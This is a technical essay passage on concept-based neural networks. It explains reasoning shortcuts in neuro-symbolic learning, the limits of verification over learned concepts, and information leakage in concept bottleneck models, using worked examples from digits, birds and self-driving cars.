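Arithmetic can leave labels ambiguous, as a stopping rule can, even though no two digits have the same value. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from only two sums, one with images of 4 and 5 and the answer 9, the other with images of 3 and 2 and the answer 5. It never sees a label for a single digit. It could read 2, 3, 4 and 5 correctly, or it could read them as 4, 1, 3 and 6. Both answers would still be right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

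If the network reads each image separately and can choose any digit from 0 to 9, ten pairs of readings add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so there are 60 ways to fit the two examples, and only one is correct. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 would leave only the correct one, because the first forces the reading of 5 and the others then follow. So whether the rules fix the meanings also depends on which combinations occur in training.

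Even a less artificial dataset can leave this kind of gap. Footage of real streets may include few frames with certain combinations of concepts, and training may not penalize a network for misidentifying the concepts in those combinations. Marconato and colleagues count this as a reasoning shortcut too, even if the network correctly identifies the concepts in every combination in its training data.

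### Counting the wrong readings

The formal definition compares the true concepts with the ones the model reports. Write $g$ for the true assignment in a scene, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and $\alpha(g)$ for the assignment that the model reports for scenes of that kind. If the model is correct, $\alpha$ is the identity, which leaves every assignment as it is. Let $\beta(c)$ be the answer that the rules give for an assignment $c$, and let $T$ be the set of true assignments that occur in training. Then $\alpha$ is a reasoning shortcut if the extractor is able to learn it, it differs from the identity, and

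$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad\text{for every } g \in T.$$

In general, $\alpha(g)$ is a probability distribution, since a model may output one thing for some pedestrians and something else for others. Deterministic shortcuts always output the same assignment for the same $g$, and there are finitely many of them. Their number is the number of deterministic maps that the extractor can learn and that preserve every answer, minus one for the identity.

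For example, the exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. A map can send each of the four possible pairs of bits to any of the four, so there are $4^4 = 256$ maps. To preserve the answers, a map must send each of 00 and 11 to either 00 or 11, and each of 01 and 10 to either 01 or 10. This leaves two options for each pair, so $2^4 = 16$ maps preserve every answer. One of these is the identity map, and the other 15 are shortcuts.

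One of the 15 mappings sends 00 and 11 to 00, and sends 01 and 10 to 01, so the first unit is always off and the second is the exclusive-or of the two bits. The network computes the answer before its output reaches the rules, and the two named units don't indicate the value of either bit.

The count falls sharply if the network must read each bit without seeing the other. Always outputting the same value for a bit loses information needed for the answer, and flipping only one bit makes every answer wrong. The only mappings left are the identity and one shortcut, which flips both bits. The rule can't exclude this shortcut, because two bits differ exactly when their opposites differ.

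The same method applies to the car. With full training data, each set of $M$ assignments that lead to the same answer multiplies the number of answer-preserving maps by $M^M$. If the only concepts are pedestrians and red lights, three assignments lead to "stop" and one leads to "go", which gives $3^3 \times 1^1 = 27$ maps, of which 26 are shortcuts. Adding a "green light" unit, which plays no part in the stopping rule, doubles these counts to six and two, and the number of shortcuts rises to $6^6 \times 2^2 - 1 = 186{,}623$.

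These totals measure how much the rules leave open, not how likely a network is to go wrong. Most of the 186,623 maps are very strange, and some are probably hard to learn from pictures. Some mistakes are also much worse than others. Most operators would worry less about a network that confuses a red light with a stop sign than about one that confuses a red light with a person.

If the model must also learn its rules, as in a concept bottleneck trained without concept annotations, wrong concepts can combine with wrong rules to give right answers. Marconato and colleagues call these combinations joint reasoning shortcuts and report that they can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts.

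### When the rules do fix the concepts

Rules can fix the meaning of the concepts they are stated over. For example, if $C_1$ and $C_2$ are yes-or-no concepts and the rule is that the answer is $2C_1 + C_2$, the four assignments give the answers 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each answer comes from exactly one assignment, so a network that gets every answer right for all four assignments must also get the concepts right.

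Marconato and colleagues present a general theorem from 2025 work led by Bortolotti. If there are no deterministic shortcuts and four assumptions hold, then any predictor that fits the answers as well as possible has learned the correct concepts. The table explains the assumptions using the car.

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The true concepts contain everything in the image that bears on the answer, and the answers follow the rules | Drivers also stop for fallen trees, and the model has no unit for them |
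| Extrapolability | Each image determines one true assignment | A parked van hides whether anyone is in the road |
| Determinism | Each assignment has one correct answer | At an amber light, both stopping and going are acceptable |
| Extremality | Mixing assignments that have different answers makes the model less sure of its answer | The inference layer takes the likeliest assignment and reports its answer as certain |

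Extremality needs more explanation because it concerns the inference layer and not the data. Take two assignments $c$ and $c'$ that lead to different answers, and suppose that the extractor gives probability $\lambda$ to one and $1 - \lambda$ to the other, with both above zero. When determinism holds, extremality says that

$$\max_y\, \beta\big(\lambda c + (1 - \lambda) c'\big)_y < 1.$$

Here $\beta(\cdot)_y$ is the probability the inference layer assigns to answer $y$. For example, if an extractor assigns 0.7 to the digits 0 and 1, and 0.3 to the digits 0 and 2, a probabilistic inference layer assigns 0.7 to a sum of 1 and 0.3 to a sum of 2. A layer that used only the most likely digits would assign probability 1 to a sum of 1, and the extractor could still assign 0.3 to the wrong digits without penalty.

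Under the probabilistic design, if a count finds no deterministic shortcuts, there are no other shortcuts either. A model that spreads its probability over several concepts is equivalent to a weighted mixture of deterministic maps, and the probability it gives to the correct answer is the weighted average of the probabilities those maps give. Each map gives either 0 or 1, so the average is 1 only if every map in the mixture gives 1. A model that always gives the correct answer probability 1 can therefore mix only maps that preserve the answers. If the identity is the only such map, the mixture contains only the identity.

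A zero count is hard to achieve, though. If the extractor can learn any map, the rules must give a different answer for every assignment that occurs in training. When a car can only stop or go, there are two possible answers, but two yes-or-no concepts have four assignments. At least two of those assignments must share an answer however the stopping rule is written, so a shortcut exists.

Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by measuring how many assignments an answer excludes on average. In the car with three concepts, "go" excludes six of the eight assignments and "stop" excludes two. An answer that determined all three concepts would exclude seven. Marconato and colleagues report that whenever the average is below this maximum, some extractor gets every answer right but has unlimited error on the concepts. This is possible because the usual loss grows without bound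 as the probability a model gives the true concept approaches zero.

Restricting the extractor helps more. In 2023, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth studied networks that read each of $k$ images with the same classifier, as in adding digits. They required the rule to give different answers for $k$ copies of one value and $k$ copies of any other. Addition meets this condition because doubling different digits gives different sums, but exclusive-or doesn't because 00 and 11 both give 0. When the condition holds, the share of wrong concepts is at most a constant times the $k$-th root of the share of wrong answers, as the share of wrong answers approaches zero.

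The root is there because some mistakes may make the answer wrong only when they occur together. Suppose the classifier misreads 10% of zeros as ones. If the mistakes are independent, it misreads both images in a pair of zeros about 1% of the time. The condition guarantees a wrong answer in those cases, but not when the classifier misreads only one image. The answers may therefore have an error rate of 1% even when the concepts have an error rate of 10%. The result also assumes that a random process supplies the training examples, so it does not cover the network that saw only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2.

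### What trained networks do

Even when a shortcut fits the data, a network may still learn the intended concepts. Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often shortcuts occur in real applications, but cite many benchmarks where researchers have found them. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested whether networks learn the intended concepts from a deliberately ambiguous task. They trained several systems on images of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using only the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6.

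The first two sums force the correct readings of 0 and 1. The others allow the network to read 2, 3 and 4 in three ways: correctly, incorrectly as 3, 2 and 3, or incorrectly as 4, 1 and 2. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 removes the ambiguity. The table gives the percentage of single digits that each system then read correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| System | The four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
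|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP, rules listing every valid pair of digits | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| NeurASP, rules written compactly | 41.0 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| Takemura and Inoue's matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |

Both shortcuts misread every 2, 3 and 4, and zeros and ones make up about 41% of the MNIST test images of these five digits. The average for the systems in the first three rows is close to that share, which suggests that they learned a shortcut in nearly every run. If each run had produced one of the three readings at random, the average would have been about 61%.

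The last two systems probably failed to fit the sums at all. This is a different problem from being stuck in shortcuts, which is how Takemura and Inoue describe these two as well. Any reading that satisfies the four sums gets the zeros and ones right, so it can't score much below 41%. A score of 19.1% is what a system would get by recognising only the zeros.

In the second column, training includes 0 + 2 = 2, so only the correct reading satisfies all the sums, yet the compact version of NeurASP still scored 41.1%. The theorem assumes a model that fits the answers as well as possible, which ordinary training may not produce. Writing the rules in a different but logically equivalent form raised the score to 97.4%.

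In another experiment, the systems received labels for every digit except 6. To learn 6, they had the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A system can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9, because the rule then never applies. Semantic Loss avoided the answer 9 for all the upside-down sixes in the test and recognised none of the upright ones. NeurASP avoided it for 98.8% of the upside-down sixes and also recognised none of the upright ones. The matrix method recognised 92.3% of the sixes, and another system, DeepStochLog, recognised 97.7%.

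The equivalent for a car would be the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" alone. A "pedestrian" unit that never came on would never violate it. The running example has a stronger rule, that the car stops exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light, but the merged model satisfies that rule too with its "pedestrian" unit permanently off.

### How hard it is to check a set of rules

An operator could try to find the shortcuts before training, since their number depends only on the rules, the combinations in the data and the maps the extractor can learn. Listing every map is infeasible for more than a few concepts, because two yes-or-no concepts allow 256 maps and three allow $8^8$, or 16,777,216.

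Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, studied how hard the problem is in principle. They treat the rules as a puzzle in which each network output must receive one concept from a list. The rules are safe if the intended solution is the only one. In one example, four outputs must receive the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once. The first and last outputs must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight solutions satisfy these rules, and the seven unintended ones are shortcuts.

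A natural check is whether any two concepts can be swapped without breaking the rules, as "pedestrian" and "red light" can. Takemura and colleagues prove that safe rules must allow no such swap when each concept is used exactly once, but that ruling out swaps is not enough to make rules safe. Suppose three outputs must take the values 0, 1 and 2, and each output must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. The intended solution is 0, 1, 2. Swapping any two of its values breaks a rule, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also satisfy the rules, and a check of pairs alone would miss them.

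They then classify three tasks by their difficulty in the worst case:

- Deciding that no shortcut exists is coNP-complete. A proposed shortcut is easy to check, because one only has to test it against the rules. Proving that there are none is as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true, and every known method for that can take a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.
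- Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true.
- Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. Here the operator has a list of possible additions, each of which fixes the correct concept for one or more outputs, and wants the fewest that remove every shortcut.

The first two results concern solutions that use each concept exactly once, while the third allows any solution. The paper outlines the proofs. For the first two, it turns a logical formula into a set of rules whose shortcuts correspond one to one with the ways of making the formula true. A fast method for finding or counting shortcuts would therefore also find or count those ways quickly, and computer scientists consider such a method very unlikely to exist.

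Worst-case results don't mean that every real set of rules is hard to check. Takemura and colleagues ran a solver on eight benchmark tasks and stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts.

| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts, any solution | Shortcuts, each concept used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST-Half (the four sums above) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
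| Kandinsky (visual patterns) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| CLE4EVR (scenes of objects) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

No search took much more than half a second, but the driving tasks have so many shortcuts that a solver finds them quickly. Proving that a large set of rules has no shortcuts is harder, and the only two tasks in the table with none have four and five outputs. The driving and visual tasks also used only two to eight artificial examples each. More examples could only lower their counts, so we can't infer from the table how many shortcuts would remain with the full BDD-OIA training set.

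### Proofs about the wrong property

A formal verification tool translates a network into a logical formula and tries to prove that the network has some property for every permitted input, including inputs that nobody has tested. In neuro-symbolic verification, the property refers to concepts, as in "the car always stops when there is a pedestrian in the road". The tool needs a definition of "pedestrian" that applies to camera images, and it gets one from a trained concept extractor.

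Write $c_{\text{ped}}(x) = 1$ when the "pedestrian" unit is on for image $x$, and $g_{\text{ped}}(x) = 1$ when a pedestrian is really there. The tool can prove that

$$c_{\text{ped}}(x) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the car stops}$$

for every $x$. The operator wants the same statement with $g_{\text{ped}}$ in place of $c_{\text{ped}}$. To get from one to the other, she also needs to know that whenever a pedestrian is there, the unit is on:

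$$g_{\text{ped}}(x) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; c_{\text{ped}}(x) = 1.$$

The proof does not cover this second statement. In the swapped ambulance, a tool could correctly prove that the vehicle never proceeds while its "pedestrian" unit is on. But that unit detects red lights, so the proof would show only that the ambulance waits at every red light, and the ambulance would still drive at people. The proof would be even easier with the merged model, because its unit never comes on and the property therefore holds even if the ambulance stops for no one.

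Checking the vehicle's decisions against its own rules would not reveal the problem either. Most neuro-symbolic predictors choose only answers that are consistent with the concepts they report, so an auditor who read the logs would find every decision justified. To find the error, she would have to compare the reported concepts with what was on the street, for example by using frames where someone had marked the pedestrians.

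## Whether an accurate concept unit carries only its concept

A concept unit can be accurate and still carry information about things other than its concept. Suppose the auditor gets her marked frames and the "pedestrian" unit is right on every one. That would justify the label on the view that a unit only has to track its concept. But accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold the unit's output falls. The rest of the model usually receives the output itself, a number such as 0.83, and its exact value can carry the extra information. Sequential training is supposed to reduce this leakage.

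For example, imagine two species of bird that are equally common, with half the birds of each species striped. A unit labelled "striped" gives these outputs:

| | Striped bird | Plain bird |
|---|---|---|
| Species A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Species B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the unit correctly classifies every bird as striped or unstriped. Whether a bird is striped gives no clue to its species, but the unit's exact output always identifies the species, because 0.9 and 0.2 occur only in species A. A small network given only this output could identify every bird's species, and anyone who looked at the unit's label would think the network had used stripes.

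Mutual information measures the problem. It is the amount by which learning one variable, $U$, reduces uncertainty about another, $V$:

$$I(U; V) = H(V) - H(V \mid U)$$

Here $H(V)$ is the uncertainty about $V$ before learning $U$, and $H(V \mid U)$ is the uncertainty that remains after. With two equally common species, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. Learning whether the bird is striped doesn't reduce it, so the true concept carries 0 bits about species. The unit's output identifies the species, so the unit carries 1 bit.

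Training on concept annotations does little to prevent this. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no concepts, the outputs in the table have an average loss of 0.164, compared with 0.163 for a clean unit that gave 0.85 to every striped bird and 0.15 to every plain one. The leaky unit does fail the alignment test of Marconato and colleagues, because its output changes with the species while the stripes stay the same, but few operators run that test.

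### The first experiments

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found signs of leakage in models trained on the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. For each of the ten clinical concepts, they trained a bottleneck with a single unit named for that concept and compared it with a predictor that received the concept's true value. If the unit carried only its concept, it should have been no more useful than the true value. Errors are on the same 0-to-3 scale as before.

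| What predicts the arthritis grade | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent model | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

For all ten concepts, the joint model's unit predicted the grade better than the true concept did. One unit predicted the grade nearly as well as ten, so it must have carried a lot of information about the grade beyond the concept it was named for. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only one of the three methods that works as intended. They described the sequential models as performing about as well as the true concepts, though these models did slightly better for nine of the ten.

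They also drew saliency maps, which estimate the parts of an image that affect a unit's output. On the bird photographs, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of three mapping methods highlighted the legs for "leg color". Both independent and joint models showed this. The researchers warned that existing saliency methods might be poorly suited to concept units. The maps could also arise without leakage. Each bird is given its species' usual annotations, so a network can predict the wing pattern by recognising the species from its head. The x-ray experiment seems much better evidence of leakage.

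Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept units can carry information beyond their concepts even under sequential training, which freezes the units before the answers can reshape them. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every image. A model given only those true values could do no better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. A network trained to predict odd or even from the outputs of the frozen units was right 69% of the time.

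The units' outputs still varied from image to image, and the variation followed the general shape of the digits. The "is a 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images differ. That direction alone can be used to tell odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy in this dataset.

### Why scores leak

A concept unit learns a boundary between images that have the concept and images that don't, and its score depends on how far an image lies from that boundary. Two images on the same side can therefore get different scores. The distance can depend on anything in the image that the earlier layers have kept, even if it is unrelated to the concept.

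Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the extra information in concept units to the training objective. The concept loss trains a unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but does not penalise it for containing more. A unit could therefore encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

Training on the task can also lead a concept unit to carry information about other concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts and set the task of deciding whether at least two were present. They trained a joint model with units for only two of the concepts. The true values of those two concepts allow at most 75% accuracy, because they determine the answer when they agree and leave a 50% chance of guessing it when they don't. The model was right more than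 90% of the time. Each of its two units could predict the third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the model had received no annotations for that concept. (The AUC is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 means no information.) Even in a model with annotated units for all three concepts, each unit predicted the other two with AUCs of about 0.65.

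### Yes-or-no concepts

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. Researchers call the rounded values hard concepts and the original scores soft concepts. Rounding would fix the "striped" unit, since it would output 1 for striped birds and 0 for plain ones in both species. In general, a hard unit that is always right has the same value as the true concept, so it can't carry any information beyond that concept.

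A hard unit that is sometimes wrong can still leak information through its mistakes. Suppose it misses one striped bird in five, but only in species B. Anyone who knows that a bird is striped and sees that the unit is off can infer the species. These mistakes can carry much less information than a score with many possible values, and the rest of the model will not learn to use them if it is trained on the true concepts.

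*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) states that hard concepts cause significantly more leakage than soft ones, and attributes the finding to Mahinpei and colleagues. Their paper reports the opposite. It tested meaningless concepts, each of which divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 with a random boundary. The table shows how often a network could tell odd from even using these concepts alone, averaged over ten runs.

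| Number of random concepts | Hard | Soft | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

Soft concepts were more useful in every row of the table, and the gap grew with the number of concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, also read the paper as showing that hard concepts leak less. The survey's statement is probably a slip.

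The hard column is still well above 50%, which Mahinpei and colleagues take as a sign that even hard concepts can encode more than we intend. But as long as the hard values match the true concepts, there is no leakage in the sense of the bird example. The answers to a hundred arbitrary yes-or-no questions about an image describe it quite well. The result is a good reason not to infer from a model's accuracy that the concepts it uses are relevant to the task.

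Rounding also discards information that an operator may want. Suppose the car's "pedestrian" and "red light" units both output 0.4. The stopping rule then gives "stop" a probability of 1 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.64, so the car stops. Rounding to hard concepts turns both units off, so the car drives on.

The other drawback is a loss of accuracy on the task, which is larger when the named concepts cover less of the task. Almudévar and colleagues tested a type of model that predicts its concepts one after another and passes on only rounded values. In a task where the named concepts gave little help, its accuracy was 24.2%, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary bottleneck. On the bird photographs, the figures were 75.5% and 77.6%. The model's scores before rounding carried about as much extra information as those of an ordinary bottleneck, so an operator who reads them instead of the rounded values would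 still have the original problem.

### Measuring leakage

Write $C_i$ for a true concept, $\hat{C}_i$ for the output of its unit and $Y$ for the correct answer to the task. Task leakage occurs when the unit carries more information about the answer than the concept does, and leakage between concepts occurs when it carries more about some other concept $C_j$:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

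Comparing the unit with its own concept is important because concepts are often related. Birds with black wings often have black tails, so even a perfect "black wings" unit would carry some information about tails.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned these definitions into scores. Their score for task leakage in unit $i$ is

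$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{C}_i; Y) - I(C_i; Y)}{H(Y)}\right)$$

which runs from 0 to 1, and they average it over the units. A similar score covers leakage between concepts, except that it compares pairs of units with pairs of true concepts.

The researchers looked for pairs of models with nearly identical results on the standard tests, to show that accuracy can miss leakage. In the most striking pair, both models learned from computer-generated images of three-dimensional shapes and reached 100% concept and task accuracy. They differed only in the weight that training gave to the concept loss. The researchers then replaced every unit's output with the true value of its concept, which should make no difference if the units carry only their concepts. One model's task accuracy stayed at 100%, while the other's fell to about 33%. Both leakage scores were higher for the model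 whose accuracy fell.

Across eight datasets, the correlation between task leakage and this kind of drop ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For an older score, computed by training extra networks to predict each concept from the other concepts' units, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The older score was also high for hard models, which should have almost no leakage. These results support the new scores, though the lowest correlation, 0.49 on images of skin lesions, leaves most of the variation unexplained.

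Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as the information about the answer that remains in the units' outputs once the true concepts are known, $I(Y; \hat{C} \mid C)$. They estimate it by training one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true concepts and the units' outputs. If the second classifier does better, the outputs must contain extra information about the answer. They tested the method mainly on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. The estimates generally fell when the true leakage did, but they varied with the type of classifier, and a few were negative, although true leakage cannot be.

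*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the amount by which a model's task accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable with the true concepts.

These measures can give different results. For example, a car's "red light" unit might output 0.9 or 0.8 at a red light and 0.2 or 0.1 otherwise, with the higher value in each pair whenever a pedestrian is present.

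| Measure | "Striped" unit, when the task is to name the species | "Red light" unit, when the task is to stop or go |
|---|---|---|
| Parisini and colleagues' task leakage | 1, the maximum | above 0 |
| Makonnen and colleagues' remaining information | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Kalampalikis and colleagues' excess accuracy | up to 50 points | 0 points |

The "red light" unit leaks, because it reveals whether there is a pedestrian. But the true concepts already determine what the car should do, so extra information can't improve the answer. The last two measures are therefore always zero for a complete set of concepts, even when the units mix those concepts badly. An operator who cares about the meaning of each label needs a measure that examines units one at a time.

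### What increases leakage

Parisini and colleagues used their scores to compare possible causes of leakage, including giving the concept loss too little weight. Increasing the weight reduced leakage in their experiments but did not remove it, and at very high weights the models often failed to learn the task.

A second cause of leakage is a representation with more room than the concept needs. Models that passed on logits, the scores before they are squeezed between 0 and 1, leaked more than models that passed on probabilities. Concept embedding models go further and represent each concept by a list of numbers. This makes them very accurate, but on the bird photographs their accuracy stays essentially the same when up to 90% of the annotated concepts are removed, so the named concepts probably contribute little to it. Giving the concept annotations more weight in these models even increased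 how much information each list carried about other concepts.

Leakage also increases when the named concepts leave out information the task needs. In the paper's example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so training may lead the "tumour grade" unit to encode signs of spread too. A doctor who corrected the grade would then also change the model's information about spread. Removing concepts from the paper's datasets increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

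The last cause of leakage is a final layer that is too simple for the task. Many bottlenecks end in a linear layer, which adds up the concepts with fixed weights, because people find it easy to read. If the answer depends on the concepts in a more complicated way, as with exclusive-or, a linear layer can't compute it. Training then tends to make the concept units do part of the computation and pass on the result. This increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons. Choosing a final layer that is easy to read may therefore make the concept units harder to interpret.

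### Removing the extra information

Almudévar and colleagues add the penalty that they found missing. For each yes-or-no concept, they choose a target output of 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and penalise the unit's output $z_i$ for differing from its target $t_i$:

$$\gamma \sum_i (z_i - t_i)^2$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, training would pull the "striped" unit towards the same value for all striped birds, whatever their species. Training also adds random noise to the outputs, which tends to mask any small differences that remain.

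To test this, the researchers left some known properties off the list of named concepts. They then measured how much the units' outputs together reduced uncertainty about these properties, beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table shows results for properties related to the task.

| Images | Uncertainty removed: ordinary | Uncertainty removed: strong penalty | Task accuracy: ordinary | Task accuracy: strong penalty |
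|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (rendered scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, the penalty removed all the measured extra information, while concept accuracy stayed at 100%. The fall in task accuracy shows how little of the ordinary models' success came from the named concepts. The ordinary models also carried information about properties irrelevant to the task, such as an object's vertical position, so information can leak even when it doesn't help with the task.

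The results for photographs are much weaker. Almost all the extra information survived on CIFAR-10, and the improvement on the birds is within the margin of error. The researchers acknowledge that the extra information is hard to remove completely when images vary a lot. This is a serious limitation because operators mostly work with such images.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested two other remedies, and neither prevented leakage. The first adds an unnamed unit in the hope that it will learn whatever the named units lack. (Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts have a similar purpose.) In a model with a missing concept, the added unit did not reliably learn that concept, and the named units continued to leak. The second, concept whitening, removes correlations between units. It failed because uncorrelated variables can still carry information about each other.

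Kalampalikis and colleagues restrict which concepts can influence which answers. In their clothing example, the answer "T-shirt" depends directly only on the concept "tops". They report that their models can avoid leakage. The restriction should stop a model from using an irrelevant concept such as "is a 4" to recognise odd numbers. But it probably would not help when the unit for a relevant concept carries extra information, because that information would travel along a permitted connection.

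### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, since annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model that uses only an incomplete list has to be less accurate, and people are unlikely to accept that. The paper argues for controlling where the extra information goes instead.

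Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose that each unit's representation $\hat{C}_i$ splits into a part $\bar{C}_i$, which changes when someone corrects the concept, and a remainder $R_i$, which does not. Write $X$ for the input, $R$ for all the remainders together, and $-i$ for every concept except $i$. The conditions are then

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

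$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

The first condition, sufficiency, requires the remainders to hold all the information in the input that helps with the task and that the concepts lack. The second, localization, requires the correctable part of each unit to be exactly as informative about the answer as its concept.

The "striped" unit fails both. Someone who corrects it replaces its whole score, so no other part is left to hold the information about species. The correctable part holds it instead, carrying 1 bit about species although the concept carries none. The leakage would have been benign if the model had given every striped bird the same score and put the species in a separate unnamed unit.

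To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that measures the task error when all the named concepts are set to their true values. The main test used 22 of the 112 bird concepts and compared two models. One had 22 named units and 500 unnamed ones and was trained with the extra term. The other had only the named units and used independent training.

| | With 500 unnamed units | Named units only |
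|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average AUC for the concepts | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The larger model was much more accurate on the task than the smaller one and predicted the concepts almost as well. It also responded well when people corrected its concepts. The two models seemed to use the concepts in similar ways. Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights for each species in each model, and the two models shared 4.31 of the five on average. Two copies of the smaller model with different random starting points shared 4.45. Without the extra training term, the larger model shared only 2.01 with the smaller one.

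This is good evidence that a model can use unnamed information without losing the benefits people expect from named concepts, but weaker evidence about what the named units contain. The concept AUC shows that a unit predicts its concept, but the "striped" unit would also get a perfect AUC. Comparing the five largest weights ignores the combined effect of 500 smaller ones, and the unnamed units must account for most of the extra 26 points of accuracy.

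Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that training can't practically target localization directly, and that it is only a hypothesis that localization arises anyway because networks favour simple solutions. The paper also concedes that leakage can make corrections less effective when the data change, and it does not try to refute concerns that leakage lets models exploit accidental patterns.

The disagreement is partly about what "leakage" means. Espinosa Zarlenga counts information in a separate unnamed unit as leakage, whereas an operator who wants to know what "striped" means only needs to worry about the unit with that name. If leakage means only extra information in the named unit, the paper mostly defends putting that information somewhere else, which critics of leakage could accept.

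They would still disagree about explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems wrong if we want to know why the model gave its answer. If the model uses only named concepts, their values and weights completely account for its answer, even when the answer is wrong. If it also uses 500 unnamed units, part of the reason for its answer has no name. An operator may reasonably accept that for the extra accuracy, as long as she can see how much of each answer came from the unnamed units.

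### What leakage does to a label

People usually take a label such as "striped" to mean that the unit is on exactly when the bird is striped, and that it passes only this information to the rest of the model. Leakage can make the second belief false even when the first is true. The label can then still be used to interpret how often the unit is on, but not to explain the model's answers.

Mahinpei and colleagues mention a model that uses a concept for increased tremors to help diagnose Parkinson's disease. The concept unit's score might predict the disease very well even if tremors hardly predict it in the data. A doctor who trusted the label would then wrongly conclude that tremors are a strong predictor, although the diagnoses were accurate and the unit had detected every tremor correctly.

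The view that the system must also use a feature in line with its label handles this case better than the tracking view. If the final layer relies on the difference between 0.9 and 0.8, part of the "striped" unit's function is to indicate species, so its name is at best incomplete. On the tracking view, the name is correct as long as the unit tracks stripes perfectly. A defender of the tracking view could require the unit to track nothing else, but this would disqualify nearly every soft unit that anyone has measured.

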